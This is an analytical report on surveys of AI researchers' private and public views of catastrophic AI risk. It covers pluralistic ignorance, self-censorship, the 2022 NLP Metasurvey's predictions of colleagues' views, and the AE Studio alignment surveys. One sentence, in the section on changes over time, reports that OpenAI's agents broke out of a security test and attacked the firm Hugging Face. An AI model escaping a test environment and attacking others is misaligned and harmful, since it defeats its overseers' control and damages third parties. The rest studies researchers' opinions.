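# Survey evidence on gaps between AI researchers' private and public views of catastrophic risk

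## Private views, public statements and beliefs about colleagues

Since 2016, several groups have surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or all-out nuclear war. A sizeable share of respondents take that chance seriously, but as far as anyone can tell, most researchers say nothing about it in public. They may be hiding their views, or each may wrongly believe that the others are not worried. It is also possible that an unusually worried minority answered the surveys, or that many respondents had no opinion until they were asked for one.

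Rough figures show the size of the mismatch. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The team had started from a list of about 21,800 names, so if the respondents were typical of that list, some 8,000 to 11,000 researchers would hold such a view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that "hundreds" of luminaries signed a widely publicised 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Even if every signatory were on the list of 21,800, more than 95% of the people on it did not sign. Those who did not sign may still have spoken publicly in lectures,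 papers or posts, which a count of signatures misses.

### Three quantities in a department of 100

A researcher's *private view* is what they report when the answer will not appear under their name. A *public statement* is what they say or sign under their own name. *Perceived opinion* is what they believe their colleagues think, and is usually measured by asking them to predict the results of the survey they are taking.

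In a hypothetical department of 100 researchers, 60 privately think there is at least a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Ten of these concerned researchers have said so publicly, and 30 of the 40 unconcerned researchers have publicly dismissed the risk. The 60 people who remain from both groups have said nothing publicly. When asked to guess how many of the 100 are concerned, members of the department answer 25 on average.

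Sixty people are concerned and ten have said so, which is a private-public gap of 50. The average guess is that 25 are concerned, which is a gap of 35 between private view and perceived opinion. The error in the guess is systematic. Of the 40 people who have spoken, ten (25%) expressed concern, so members who judge their colleagues by what they hear will guess about 25.

### What each explanation predicts

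The table shows how the same department would look under different explanations. The survey column gives the percentage of questionnaire answers that would express concern, which may differ from the percentage of people who are actually concerned.

| Explanation | Truly concerned | Survey result | Publicly concerned | Publicly unconcerned | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance alone | 60 | 60% | 10 | 30 | 25 |
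| Self-censorship alone | 60 | 60% | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Preference falsification | 60 | 60% | 10 | 70 | 13 |
| Nonresponse bias | 20 | 50% | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Unformed opinion | 20 | 60% or 30% | 10 | 30 | 25 |

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think, typically because they infer it from public behaviour. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, stresses that an investigator has to measure both what people privately think and what they believe the group thinks, and then compare the two. Low public concern is not enough to show pluralistic ignorance, and neither is a belief that colleagues are unconcerned, since that belief may be correct.

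*I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, describes a common method of comparison, which subtracts each person's own attitude from their estimate of others' attitudes. The study criticizes this method because the resulting score hides where on the scale the two answers fall. Applied to the department, the method has a simpler flaw. It would show a discrepancy for an unconcerned member who correctly guesses that 60 colleagues are concerned, even though that member has made no mistake. Comparing the average guess with the actual count avoids this.

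The term also has a strict and a loose use. The department example meets the strict definition, because a majority is concerned and members take it for a minority. Some authors also apply the term to any sizeable underestimate, even when people correctly identify the majority view. The loose use matters for AI risk because the shares that Grace and colleagues report are mostly below one half. If 40% of a field were concerned and everyone guessed 15%, members would greatly underestimate their colleagues' concern but still be right that most are unconcerned.

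People who are uncertain also tend to guess percentages nearer 50% than the true value, which is called *compression toward the middle*. Unsure colleagues may guess 35% when 20% of members are concerned, and 65% when 80% are. Both errors can arise without anyone having misread public behaviour.

*Self-censorship* means withholding a view because one expects bad consequences from stating it. It creates a gap between private views and public statements because some people who hold a view say nothing. Researchers' average guess about their colleagues' views may still be accurate, too high or too low. A private-public gap does not prove self-censorship, since people also keep quiet when they are busy, bored by the subject, or see no reason why anyone would want their opinion. Showing self-censorship requires evidence that the people who stayed silent expected bad consequences from speaking.

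*Preference falsification* occurs when social pressure leads a person to publicly state a view they do not hold. In the table, 70 members publicly dismiss the risk but only 40 do so privately, so at least 30 of the 70 must be misstating their view. In the original department, public dismissals do not outnumber private ones, so all 30 could be sincere.

The two remaining explanations concern the survey more than the department. *Nonresponse bias* is error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't on the subject of the survey. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 are concerned, and that 15 of those 20 return the questionnaire, along with 15 of the 80 others. Half of the 30 replies then express concern. An analyst who applies that 50% to the whole department will find a large private-public gap, most of which does not exist. The analyst will also wrongly conclude that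 the department shows pluralistic ignorance, because its members correctly guess that 20 are concerned.

An *unformed opinion* is an answer given on the spot by someone who had no settled view before being asked. Suppose that in a group of 100 members, 20 are concerned, 30 are unconcerned, and 50 have no settled view. If the question's wording leads 40 of the undecided to choose the concerned answer, the survey result is 60% concerned. If a different wording leads only 10 of them to choose it, the result is 30%. An average guess that 25% of members are concerned would look badly wrong under the first wording but nearly right under the second. The undecided members are silent in public because they have no view to report.

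If this explanation is right, answers should change with the wording of the question, and some do. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from related work, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart when asked in different ways. They suspect that AI researchers, who are trained in quantitative work, would be less affected by wording. But only 10.3% of their own respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Unstable answers can also come from people with firm views. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 researchers and experts, one group replied that far too little is known to make an estimate. People who firmly hold that position can still give inconsistent answers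 when a survey requires a percentage.

### Silence and misperception can come apart

Self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance can each exist without the other, but people often treat them as one phenomenon because each can feed the other. When concerned researchers keep quiet, their colleagues can mistake the silence for indifference, which gives everyone a stronger reason to keep quiet.

In the department whose members correctly guess 60, colleagues have talked over lunch for years and know one another's views well. They stay silent in public because an employer or funder might object, or a journalist might make them look foolish. These risks come from outside the group, so knowing what colleagues think does not reduce them. Telling these researchers the survey results would not lead any of them to speak publicly.

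In the reverse case, nobody is afraid to speak. The unconcerned members happen to enjoy arguing online and most of the concerned ones don't, so people overestimate how many are unconcerned. Publishing the survey results would correct this mistake at once, but might not lead to any new public statements.

A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, provides a real example of the ambiguity. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found that 67% of respondents considered most published NLP research to be of dubious scientific value, and that respondents had underestimated this share by 19 percentage points. The team offers two possible reasons. Critics of the field may be less likely to voice their views in public, possibly because they censor themselves. Or people may hear the critics but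 think them less representative than they are, which could happen without any self-censorship. The survey data are not enough to choose between these explanations.

### The gap can run either way

Discussions of hidden concern usually assume that public statements understate private worry. Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, made that claim when he resigned in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press while "the same people express fear privately". Such direct testimony about a private-public gap is rare, but this is one former employee's account of conversations that outsiders cannot check.

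Public statements can just as well overstate private concern. A company may gain from the impression that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a safety researcher's funding may depend on the danger. Researchers whose colleagues are all worried may also have reason to hide a low estimate. If 20 members of the department are concerned but 35 sign an alarmed letter, the 15 extra signatories are falsifying their preferences in a direction that people seldom look for. Coxon felt it necessary to add that the fear was not "a marketing stunt". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that when marketing came up in a filmed interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind went further and encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

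Both distortions can also occur at once. If 15 concerned members keep quiet and 15 unconcerned members sign, the number of signers still equals the number of concerned members, even though 30 people have misrepresented or withheld their views.

### Most studies measure one or two of the quantities

Observing a private-public gap directly would require asking researchers for their views confidentially and comparing the answers with what the same people have said under their own names. The main surveys do not do this. Grace and colleagues measured private views. They also asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task, but did not ask this about risk. Michael and colleagues measured both private views and beliefs about colleagues' views, which nearly matched on their catastrophe question, at 36% and 37%, but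 they did not record public statements. Open letters record only public statements.

Measuring the private-public gap usually means comparing different groups of people, and the choice of groups can determine the answer. When the survey results are compared with the number of signatures on the 2023 statement, researchers appear to understate their concern in public. Comparing the surveys with the filmed interviews in which Phuong appeared, a series of twelve with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, suggests instead that researchers overstate it. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about one half, far above the median of 10% in the latest survey by AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace and colleagues' work. But the interviews can't support that conclusion, as their makers at the nonprofit Palisade Research acknowledge, because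 they approached people through their own contacts, mostly those with something to say agreed, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts' latest survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Many of the best-known public warnings come from these companies.

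Groups can give very different estimates even when nobody is hiding their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of one of Grace and colleagues' questions. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The study attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, changes in the question and its answer format, and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

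Changes in what one group says over time are also hard to interpret. After Coxon resigned, many of his colleagues and other researchers aired similar views, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Self-censorship would produce a wave like that, because speaking out is easier once someone else has. But in July, two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face, and some of the new speakers may have changed their minds. Without private answers from the same people before and after, both explanations fit equally well.

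### Anonymity, confidentiality and sincerity

In an *anonymous* survey nobody, including the organisers, can connect an answer with a name, but respondents have to trust that the design ensures this. In a *confidential* survey the organisers can make the connection, and respondents have to trust their promise not to reveal it.

The surveys of AI researchers were closer to confidential than their wording suggests. Grace and colleagues emailed each recipient a private link and said that the results would be anonymized. They later looked up public information on a sample of respondents, such as gender and citation counts, and tested whether it correlated with their answers, which required someone to know who had given which answers. Michael and colleagues told respondents that their answers were anonymous and let them identify themselves at the end. They also asked for details including country,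 job sector, gender and year of first publication. They counted 6,323 people in the target group, few enough that a combination of these details may identify one person.

Some methods require less trust. One is the *list experiment*, which neither team used. Half of the department would see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half would see the same three plus the statement about catastrophe. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% agree with the added statement, and no individual has revealed their view. The estimate is much noisier than one from a direct question, so the method needs a large sample.

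Even perfect anonymity removes only the fear of exposure. Respondents may still have no opinion, or may answer with the published headline in mind. They may also withhold their views out of habit. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, which criticises asking people which norms a robot should follow, warns that people who believe nobody shares their view may withhold it when asked, so pluralistic ignorance can distort the data that would reveal it.

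Michael and colleagues concede part of this about their own survey. They suggest reading the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", since a respondent may agree with a statement to side with a camp. They add that the same distortion should affect respondents' predictions of their colleagues' answers, so comparing the two remains meaningful. That defence works for what the survey measured, which is whether researchers can predict those answers. But a researcher could predict them well by anticipating the signalling and still be wrong about what colleagues believe.

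## The 2022 NLP survey that asked researchers to predict their colleagues' answers

In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers about 32 contentious statements on their field, including one about catastrophe. Respondents to the NLP Community Metasurvey said whether they agreed with each statement and predicted how many of their colleagues would. The team took the idea from the PhilPapers surveys of philosophers.

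In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed with the statement about catastrophe, and the average prediction was 37%. Respondents misjudged their colleagues badly on several other subjects. People sometimes cite the survey as evidence that AI researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are, but the result on catastrophe does not support this.

### How the survey worked

For each statement, respondents chose between agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. The team left out a neutral option and told people to choose a "weakly" answer even if they leaned only slightly one way. Those who could not take a side could reply that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. Fewer than 20% did so on any statement, and the published percentages exclude them. So "36% agreed" means 36% of those who took a side, including people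 who leaned only slightly towards agreeing.

At the end of each themed group of statements, respondents estimated what percentage of the community would agree or weakly agree, choosing one of five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. The team averaged the estimates by counting each choice as the midpoint of its range, so 20–40% counted as 30%.

This method is too coarse to support a claim of accuracy to within one percentage point. If every respondent had correctly placed agreement on catastrophe in the 20–40% range, the average would have been 30%, which would have looked like an underestimate. Very different mixtures of answers can produce an average of 37%. If 65% of respondents choose 20–40% and the other 35% choose 40–60%, the average is 37% and nobody is far off. The average is also 37% if 30% choose 0–20%, 25% choose 20–40%, 25% choose 40–60% and 20% choose 60–80%, but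 then three quarters of respondents have picked a wrong range.

The team wanted to survey active researchers, defined as people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition, about 5% of the 6,323 eligible researchers. All published results come from these 327.

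The team advertised the survey on Twitter, in an email to ACL members, in Slack channels, and with flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin. It also wrote personally to 568 prolific authors and promised a $10 donation to charity for each response. Of the respondents, 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter, and about three quarters used Twitter to follow or join discussions of the field. Some 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 8% were from the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 26% of members. One team member posted the survey on WeChat to reach researchers in China, but few replied. Academics made up 73% of the sample.

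These skews matter for the predictions as well as the opinions. Respondents were predicting the views of all eligible authors, but the team could check the predictions only against the 327 who answered, so some apparent errors may come from an unusual sample. For example, 77% of respondents agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field, while the average prediction was 61%. Agreement was 82% in academia and only 58% in industry, so respondents may have pictured more colleagues from industry than the sample contained. But for true agreement to be as low as 61%, nearly nine in ten eligible authors would have to work in industry, which is hard to believe of a group that the team selected by its publications. The skew therefore probably explains only part of that error.

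On the catastrophe question, respondents predicted 37% agreement and 36% agreed, but a skewed sample could have made the prediction look more accurate than it was. If worried authors were more willing to respond, true agreement was below 36% and the prediction was too high.

### Right about catastrophe, wrong about scaling

Four statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and major risks. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, though the team did not define the term and told respondents to use the definition they thought the community should use. The table shows the results for these four statements and three others where predictions were far off.

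| Statement (shortened) | Actually agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent developments are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
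| Scaling up existing techniques will solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

For the catastrophe statement, respondents were asked whether it is "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". On average, they correctly predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The match was so close partly by luck, since even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of five or six points around the 36% who agreed. But if NLP researchers had been hiding widespread concern from one another, the average prediction should have been well below the actual figure, and it was not.

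Predictions were almost as accurate for the two statements about AGI. Michael and colleagues describe AGI as a known controversy, meaning that the community is divided over it and knows it. Respondents underestimated agreement about revolutionary social change by 16 points, but they correctly predicted that most of their colleagues would agree, so this error does not meet the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance either.

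Respondents were most wrong about their colleagues' views on how NLP research should be done. Only 17% believed that larger versions of established techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, but the average prediction was 47%. 82% wanted the field to take more from sciences such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science, a result that only 11% of respondents had expected. The team suggests that public discussion, full of recent successes with very large models, had misled people about what their colleagues thought, which is how pluralistic ignorance is supposed to arise.

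Two statements clearly meet the strict definition, because a solid majority agreed with each while the average prediction was that less than half would. The first, mentioned earlier, is that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, for which the average prediction was 48%. The second is that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably take inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science, with which 61% agreed, compared with an average prediction of 42%. The survey therefore shows pluralistic ignorance on these subjects but not on AI risk.

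Some people outside the field were more surprised by the answers about AI risk. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post by one of the survey's organisers, summarised the results for readers interested in AI safety. One commenter replied that before seeing the results they would have expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic. This is not pluralistic ignorance, because the commenter misjudged the views of a group they did not belong to.

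### Individuals were much less accurate than the average

Individual predictions can be inaccurate even when their average is accurate. In an earlier version of their paper, Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their predictions and calculated each group's average error across all the statements. The errors ranged from 18.5 points among the "slightly confident" to 20.9 points among the only 5% of respondents who called themselves "completely confident".

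Some simple comparisons, worked out from the published percentages, show how large these errors are. Because predictions came in ranges, someone who always chose the correct range would still have missed by about 5 points on average. Someone who knew nothing about the field and chose 40–60% every time would have missed by about 17 points, which is better than any of the confidence groups managed. The average of all respondents' predictions missed by about 12. People erred in different directions, and many of their errors cancelled out. (All this assumes that the team measured individual errors from the midpoints of the ranges, as it did when it calculated the averages.)

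An average prediction can be close to the actual result even when many individual predictions are far off. When asked whether governments should regulate NLP systems, 41% of respondents agreed, and the average prediction was 35%. Yet 31% of respondents had predicted that at most a fifth of their colleagues would agree, and higher guesses from the others brought the average up.

The team did not publish a separate figure for individual errors on the catastrophe statement, but there is little reason to think that people predicted that one much better. This limits what the accurate average can show about self-censorship, because a researcher deciding whether to mention the risk at a conference acts on their own belief about the audience. Someone who thinks only one colleague in ten shares the worry may keep quiet, even if somebody else thinks seven in ten do. The 37% average shows that respondents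 did not underestimate their colleagues' concern as a group, but a large minority of them could still have done so.

### Compression toward the middle

Respondents' prediction errors followed a pattern that had little to do with the subject of the statements. They overestimated support for all six views that had less than 40% support and underestimated it for all 17 that had at least 58%. Guesses that were too close to the middle of the scale would produce this pattern.

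To see how much of the error compression could account for, one can plot the average prediction for each of the 32 statements against actual agreement and draw the best-fitting straight line through the points. Michael and colleagues did not do this, so the calculation that follows is not theirs, though it uses the percentages in their charts. The line is approximately

predicted = 25 + 0.44 × actual

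so when actual agreement is 10 points higher, the average prediction is only about 4.4 points higher. The line matches the truth at about 45%. Above that point it gives predictions that are too low, and below it predictions that are too high. The correlation between predicted and actual agreement is 0.77, and a typical statement lies about 7 points from the line.

For the statement about revolutionary social change, the line gives 25 + 0.44 × 73, or about 57%, which matches what respondents predicted. The 16-point underestimate therefore looks like the error that respondents made about any view with this much support. They made similar errors on two other statements. Some 74% agreed that ethics can conflict with scientific progress, and 72% that the field focuses too much on scale, but the average predictions were 59% and 58%. Anyone arguing that researchers are especially blind to their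 colleagues' expectations of AI would need to explain why they also underestimated agreement with these two statements.

For catastrophe, the line gives 25 + 0.44 × 36, or about 41%, and the actual prediction was 37%. Respondents therefore guessed slightly lower than they usually did for a view with this level of support. A determined defender of the pluralistic ignorance explanation could argue that this may conceal an underestimate, since compression normally pushes predictions upward for a minority view. On the line, a prediction of 37% corresponds to actual agreement of about 27%. By this argument, respondents really thought that about 27% of their colleagues took catastrophe seriously, and compression happened to raise their predictions close to the actual 36%.

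The argument is possible but weak. Of the other 31 statements, 20 lie further from the line than this one, so a four-point difference is not unusual. The result also depends heavily on the scaling statement, which is the largest outlier. Without it, the slope rises to 0.50, the expected prediction for catastrophe falls to 39%, and using the line in reverse gives about 31% instead of 27%. The expected prediction for social change hardly moves, at 58%. Other choices matter less. Leaving the four statements about AGI and risk out of the fit still gives expected predictions of 57% for social change and 41% for catastrophe. For four statements, the paper's text gives slightly different percentages from its charts, but using the text's figures changes each expected prediction by less than half a point.

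The accurate prediction also doesn't prove that NLP researchers know their colleagues well. The line matches actual support at 45%, so respondents were likely to do fairly well on any statement with support near that level, even if they knew nothing about it. Support for the catastrophe statement was 36%, only nine points away. That made it an easy case, but respondents could still get such cases wrong. The claim that text-only tests can measure a model's understanding of language also had 36% support, and respondents predicted 47%.

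### Why people guess toward the middle

Michael and colleagues also observe that very few issues were noticeably more controversial than respondents had expected. They suggest that social media may amplify controversy and make settled questions look open, or that respondents may have drifted toward 50% when they were unsure. Either explanation would produce the same shallow slope in a fitted line, since respondents would sincerely misjudge their colleagues if loud minorities on Twitter made every question look evenly split.

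Research on other kinds of estimates suggests first considering whether the errors come from a general bias in how people estimate proportions. In *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) studied how people in 14 countries estimated the size of groups such as immigrants and Christians. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones almost regardless of which groups they were, and they make similar errors when estimating what share of the dots on a screen are black. Americans, for example, told a Gallup poll that more than 20% of the population was lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure seemed to be about 3%. Journalists and scholars have tended to blame errors like this on fear of the group or its prominence in the media, but Landy and colleagues argue that researchers should account for the general tendency before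 turning to topic-specific explanations.

They call the tendency uncertainty-based rescaling, and it can be reasonable. Suppose someone who knows no Cambodian Americans is asked what share of Americans are of Cambodian descent. Their experience suggests a share near zero, but they also know that their acquaintances are a small, unrepresentative sample and that most groups people ask about are larger than that. A sensible guess falls between zero and the size of a typical group. Guessing this way usually gives answers that are too high for tiny groups and too low for large majorities, but it makes errors smaller overall.

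According to Landy and colleagues, people do this blending with odds rather than percentages. If 20% of researchers hold a view, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For a person with no other information, 50% is a natural starting point, with odds of 1. Someone who weights the two equally, by averaging the logarithms of the odds, arrives at odds of 0.5, or 33%. In the same way, 80% support becomes 67%. The full curve is S-shaped, but a straight line is a fair approximation between 17% and 89%, the range of actual agreement in the Metasurvey.

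The survey's format adds to the effect. A respondent who is wrong about a view with 88% support can only guess too low, because 80–100% is the highest range on offer. Random mistakes therefore lower the average prediction for very popular views and raise it for very unpopular ones.

Respondents may also have assumed that other people think as they do. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of how differently people understand the same words, participants tended to believe about two thirds of the others would agree with them, even when hardly anyone did. If NLP researchers reasoned like this about catastrophe, the 36% who agreed would have predicted 67% agreement and the 64% who disagreed would have predicted 33%, for an average of about 45%. For social change, the same reasoning gives 58%, close to the actual prediction of 57%. So this assumption can pull average predictions toward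 50% even if nobody feels uncertain. It fits the catastrophe result less well, since the actual average prediction was 37%, which is closer to the fitted line's 41% than to 45%. A direct test would compare the predictions of people who agreed with those of people who disagreed, but the published averages combine the two groups.

Researchers still dispute how much rescaling explains. *The psychophysics of society* attributes most of the error in individuals' demographic estimates to it, and Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, apply it to Americans' estimates of ethnic and religious minorities. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that their own experiments show a further cause. They argue that people notice and remember what is rare, so they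 perceive minorities as larger than they are even before anyone asks them for a number.

Errors in the Metasurvey could support either side. For the statement about benchmarks, the line gives 64% and respondents predicted 65%, so compression could account for the whole 23-point error. For the scaling statement, the line gives only 33% and respondents predicted 47%. Something besides compression seems to have raised that prediction, and a small, conspicuous group of enthusiasts is an obvious candidate. For interdisciplinary work, the line gives 61% and respondents predicted 53%, so compression could account for most of the error. If respondents had noticed and remembered the researchers who warned of catastrophe in the same way as the scaling enthusiasts, predictions for the catastrophe statement should also have been well above the line, but they were slightly below it.

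Compression also complicates a more ambitious use of the predictions. Michael and colleagues mention a method for inferring the correct answer to a question by choosing the one that proves more popular than people predicted. It works well for factual questions that only a well-informed minority can answer. Here it would favor the claim about revolutionary social change but not the one about catastrophe. However, respondents underestimated the popularity of 24 of the 32 views, including nearly every majority view, so the method would mostly select the majority's answers. Michael and colleagues do not treat the surprisingly popular answers as likely to be true.

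### What people meant when they agreed

Respondents sent in a good deal of criticism of the catastrophe statement, and much of it bears on what the 36% means.

The main difficulty in interpreting the result is the word "plausible", which Michael and colleagues acknowledge some people may read as "possible" and others as "likely". A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers* suggested that for some readers the word might mean a chance of 1% or more, and for others only that they would accept the storyline in a film. The organiser replied that the wording varied between statements because people who tested early drafts had pushed for versions that sounded more open to debate. Because the word is ambiguous, two researchers who both put the risk at 2% could have given opposite answers. The 36% therefore cannot be converted into a probability, or compared directly with the share of Grace and colleagues'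 respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents took "plausible" to mean only "possible". Of those who expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world, 32% also agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect a positive effect. The team offers two explanations for why some people agreed with both statements. They may have thought a catastrophe was possible but unlikely, or they may have thought the potential benefits were large enough to outweigh a serious risk.

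Some respondents objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI". In their view, AI systems do not decide anything, since everything they do follows from human choices about data, design and deployment. Someone with this view could reject the statement and still believe that people will cause a disaster by using AI.

Those who accepted the phrase pictured very different events. Some dismissed the idea because they thought nobody would ever give an AI system control of nuclear weapons. Others thought a system with a minor role, as one warning indicator among several, could set off a disaster if it made a mistake at a tense moment between nuclear powers. The organiser's summary mentions scenarios in which a system fails in a situation unlike its training data, and a weapons launch follows. Agreement with the statement therefore covers ordinary malfunctions as well as the loss of control to a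 very capable AI that people usually have in mind when they discuss extinction.

Some people would have agreed with a statement that set the bar lower than all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many respondents are seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI. That is reasonable if "negative impacts" includes harms well short of catastrophe. As an estimate of concern about catastrophe, 36% could be too low or too high, because the objection to "decisions" will have kept some worried people from agreeing and a weak reading of "plausible" will have led some who were hardly worried to agree.

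Agreement also varied between groups, at 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. Since each group made up about a quarter of the sample, agreement must have been roughly 33% among everyone except women and 30% among everyone outside the minority groups. The team suggests that the higher figures reflect pessimism about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has harmed these groups disproportionately. The team did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this is a guess. The association is also modest, with a correlation of 0.19 between belonging to a minority and agreeing with the statement, where 1 would be a perfect match.

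Some respondents' concern about catastrophe may not have been about AGI. In a further analysis, the team looked for sets of answers that tended to go together. In one set, people who thought AGI important also thought the field was moving toward it. The catastrophe statement was most prominent in a different set, which the team labelled "deep learning pessimism". That set also included the views that research on explaining models is on the wrong track, that most NLP research is dubious, and that the field's future impact will not be good. It accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who agreed with the catastrophe statement were also somewhat more likely to agree with the statements about AGI. But at least some of the 36% seem to have been critics of current AI who distrusted it because they thought it worked badly.

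Haste may also have made the answers less clear. The team told respondents that the survey would take about 20 minutes, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each of the 32 statements and 32 predictions, even before the questions about the respondent's background. The team suspects that some people replaced a hard question with an easier one, and opinions produced this way are close to unformed. For example, when asked whether AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they may have answered whether AI will make things strange fairly soon.

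The team thinks that some respondents may have answered to side with a camp. The statement about catastrophe was prone to this because warnings of AI disaster already had well-known supporters and critics in 2022. Others may have agreed with a statement because they thought the received wisdom needed correcting, regardless of what they would have said in a neutral assessment. The team considered showing half of the respondents a negated version of each statement, which might have revealed the effect, but decided that this would make the results too complicated to analyse. It also pointed out that people who would attack a statement would not always defend its opposite.

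The ambiguity of "plausible" also affects the predictions. A respondent who took it to mean "likely" would expect few colleagues to agree, while one who took it to mean "possible" would expect many, even if both had the same picture of what their colleagues believe about AI. Some of the disagreement between individual predictions may therefore be about the meaning of the word, and the average may have been accurate partly because misreadings cancelled out.

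### No repeat since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated the Metasurvey. Its figures predate ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that views on scale and AGI might have changed. The prediction of 37% may also be out of date. NLP researchers have since heard far more from one another about catastrophic risk, which could have made their predictions more accurate, or less accurate if the people who speak most are unrepresentative.

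*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) is the nearest successor in the same community. It lists the Metasurvey among earlier surveys and recruited respondents in a similar way. Its 303 respondents came from NLP, machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. Only 29% regarded current NLP systems as intelligent, and 16.2% saw the development of intelligent systems as a goal of their research. The survey is about the concept of intelligence, so its results can't be compared with the 36% of Metasurvey respondents who thought an AI catastrophe plausible.

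*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey on a different subject, asked experts what proportion of citizens would believe that digital minds (roughly, computers with conscious experience) exist, ten years after the first one is created. It also asked them to predict the median answer of their own expert group. Those working on AI research and policy predicted 53.9%, and the actual median was 57.5%. The other three groups also guessed too low, by between 4.3 and 8.4 points, though none of the differences was statistically significant. All four medians were above 50%, so compression toward 50% would push the guesses down, as it did for most majority views in the Metasurvey. Compression alone can't explain the guess of the specialists in digital minds, who predicted 46.6% when their median was 55%, because it wouldn't push a guess below 50%.

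## AI safety researchers and forecasters predicting one another

People who work on AI safety have little to lose by admitting that they worry about catastrophe. If they still misjudge one another, worried people keeping quiet can't be the only reason researchers misjudge their colleagues. Two projects asked people in or near this field to predict one another's views. Both found substantial errors, and the errors about AI risk were mostly overestimates of how alarmed others were.

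### The AE Studio surveys

In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), ran two surveys. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one sampled about 125 technical alignment researchers. The other sampled about 250 effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good) who were not doing technical alignment work.

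Nearly all respondents came through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where these communities gather. AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*, one of the recruiting posts, advertised a 10-to-15-minute form, and the company gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part, and 18% of the alignment respondents said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. But most were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years.

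Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first in the form "I think X" and later in the form "I think the community believes X". For causes and research directions, the scale ran from "very unpromising" to "very promising".

| Group and subject | Own views | Predicted views |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers: AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | The community expects it |
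| Alignment researchers: advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Alignment researchers: significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |
| Alignment researchers: most promising research directions | Testing models and studying their internals first, theory last | Much the same order |
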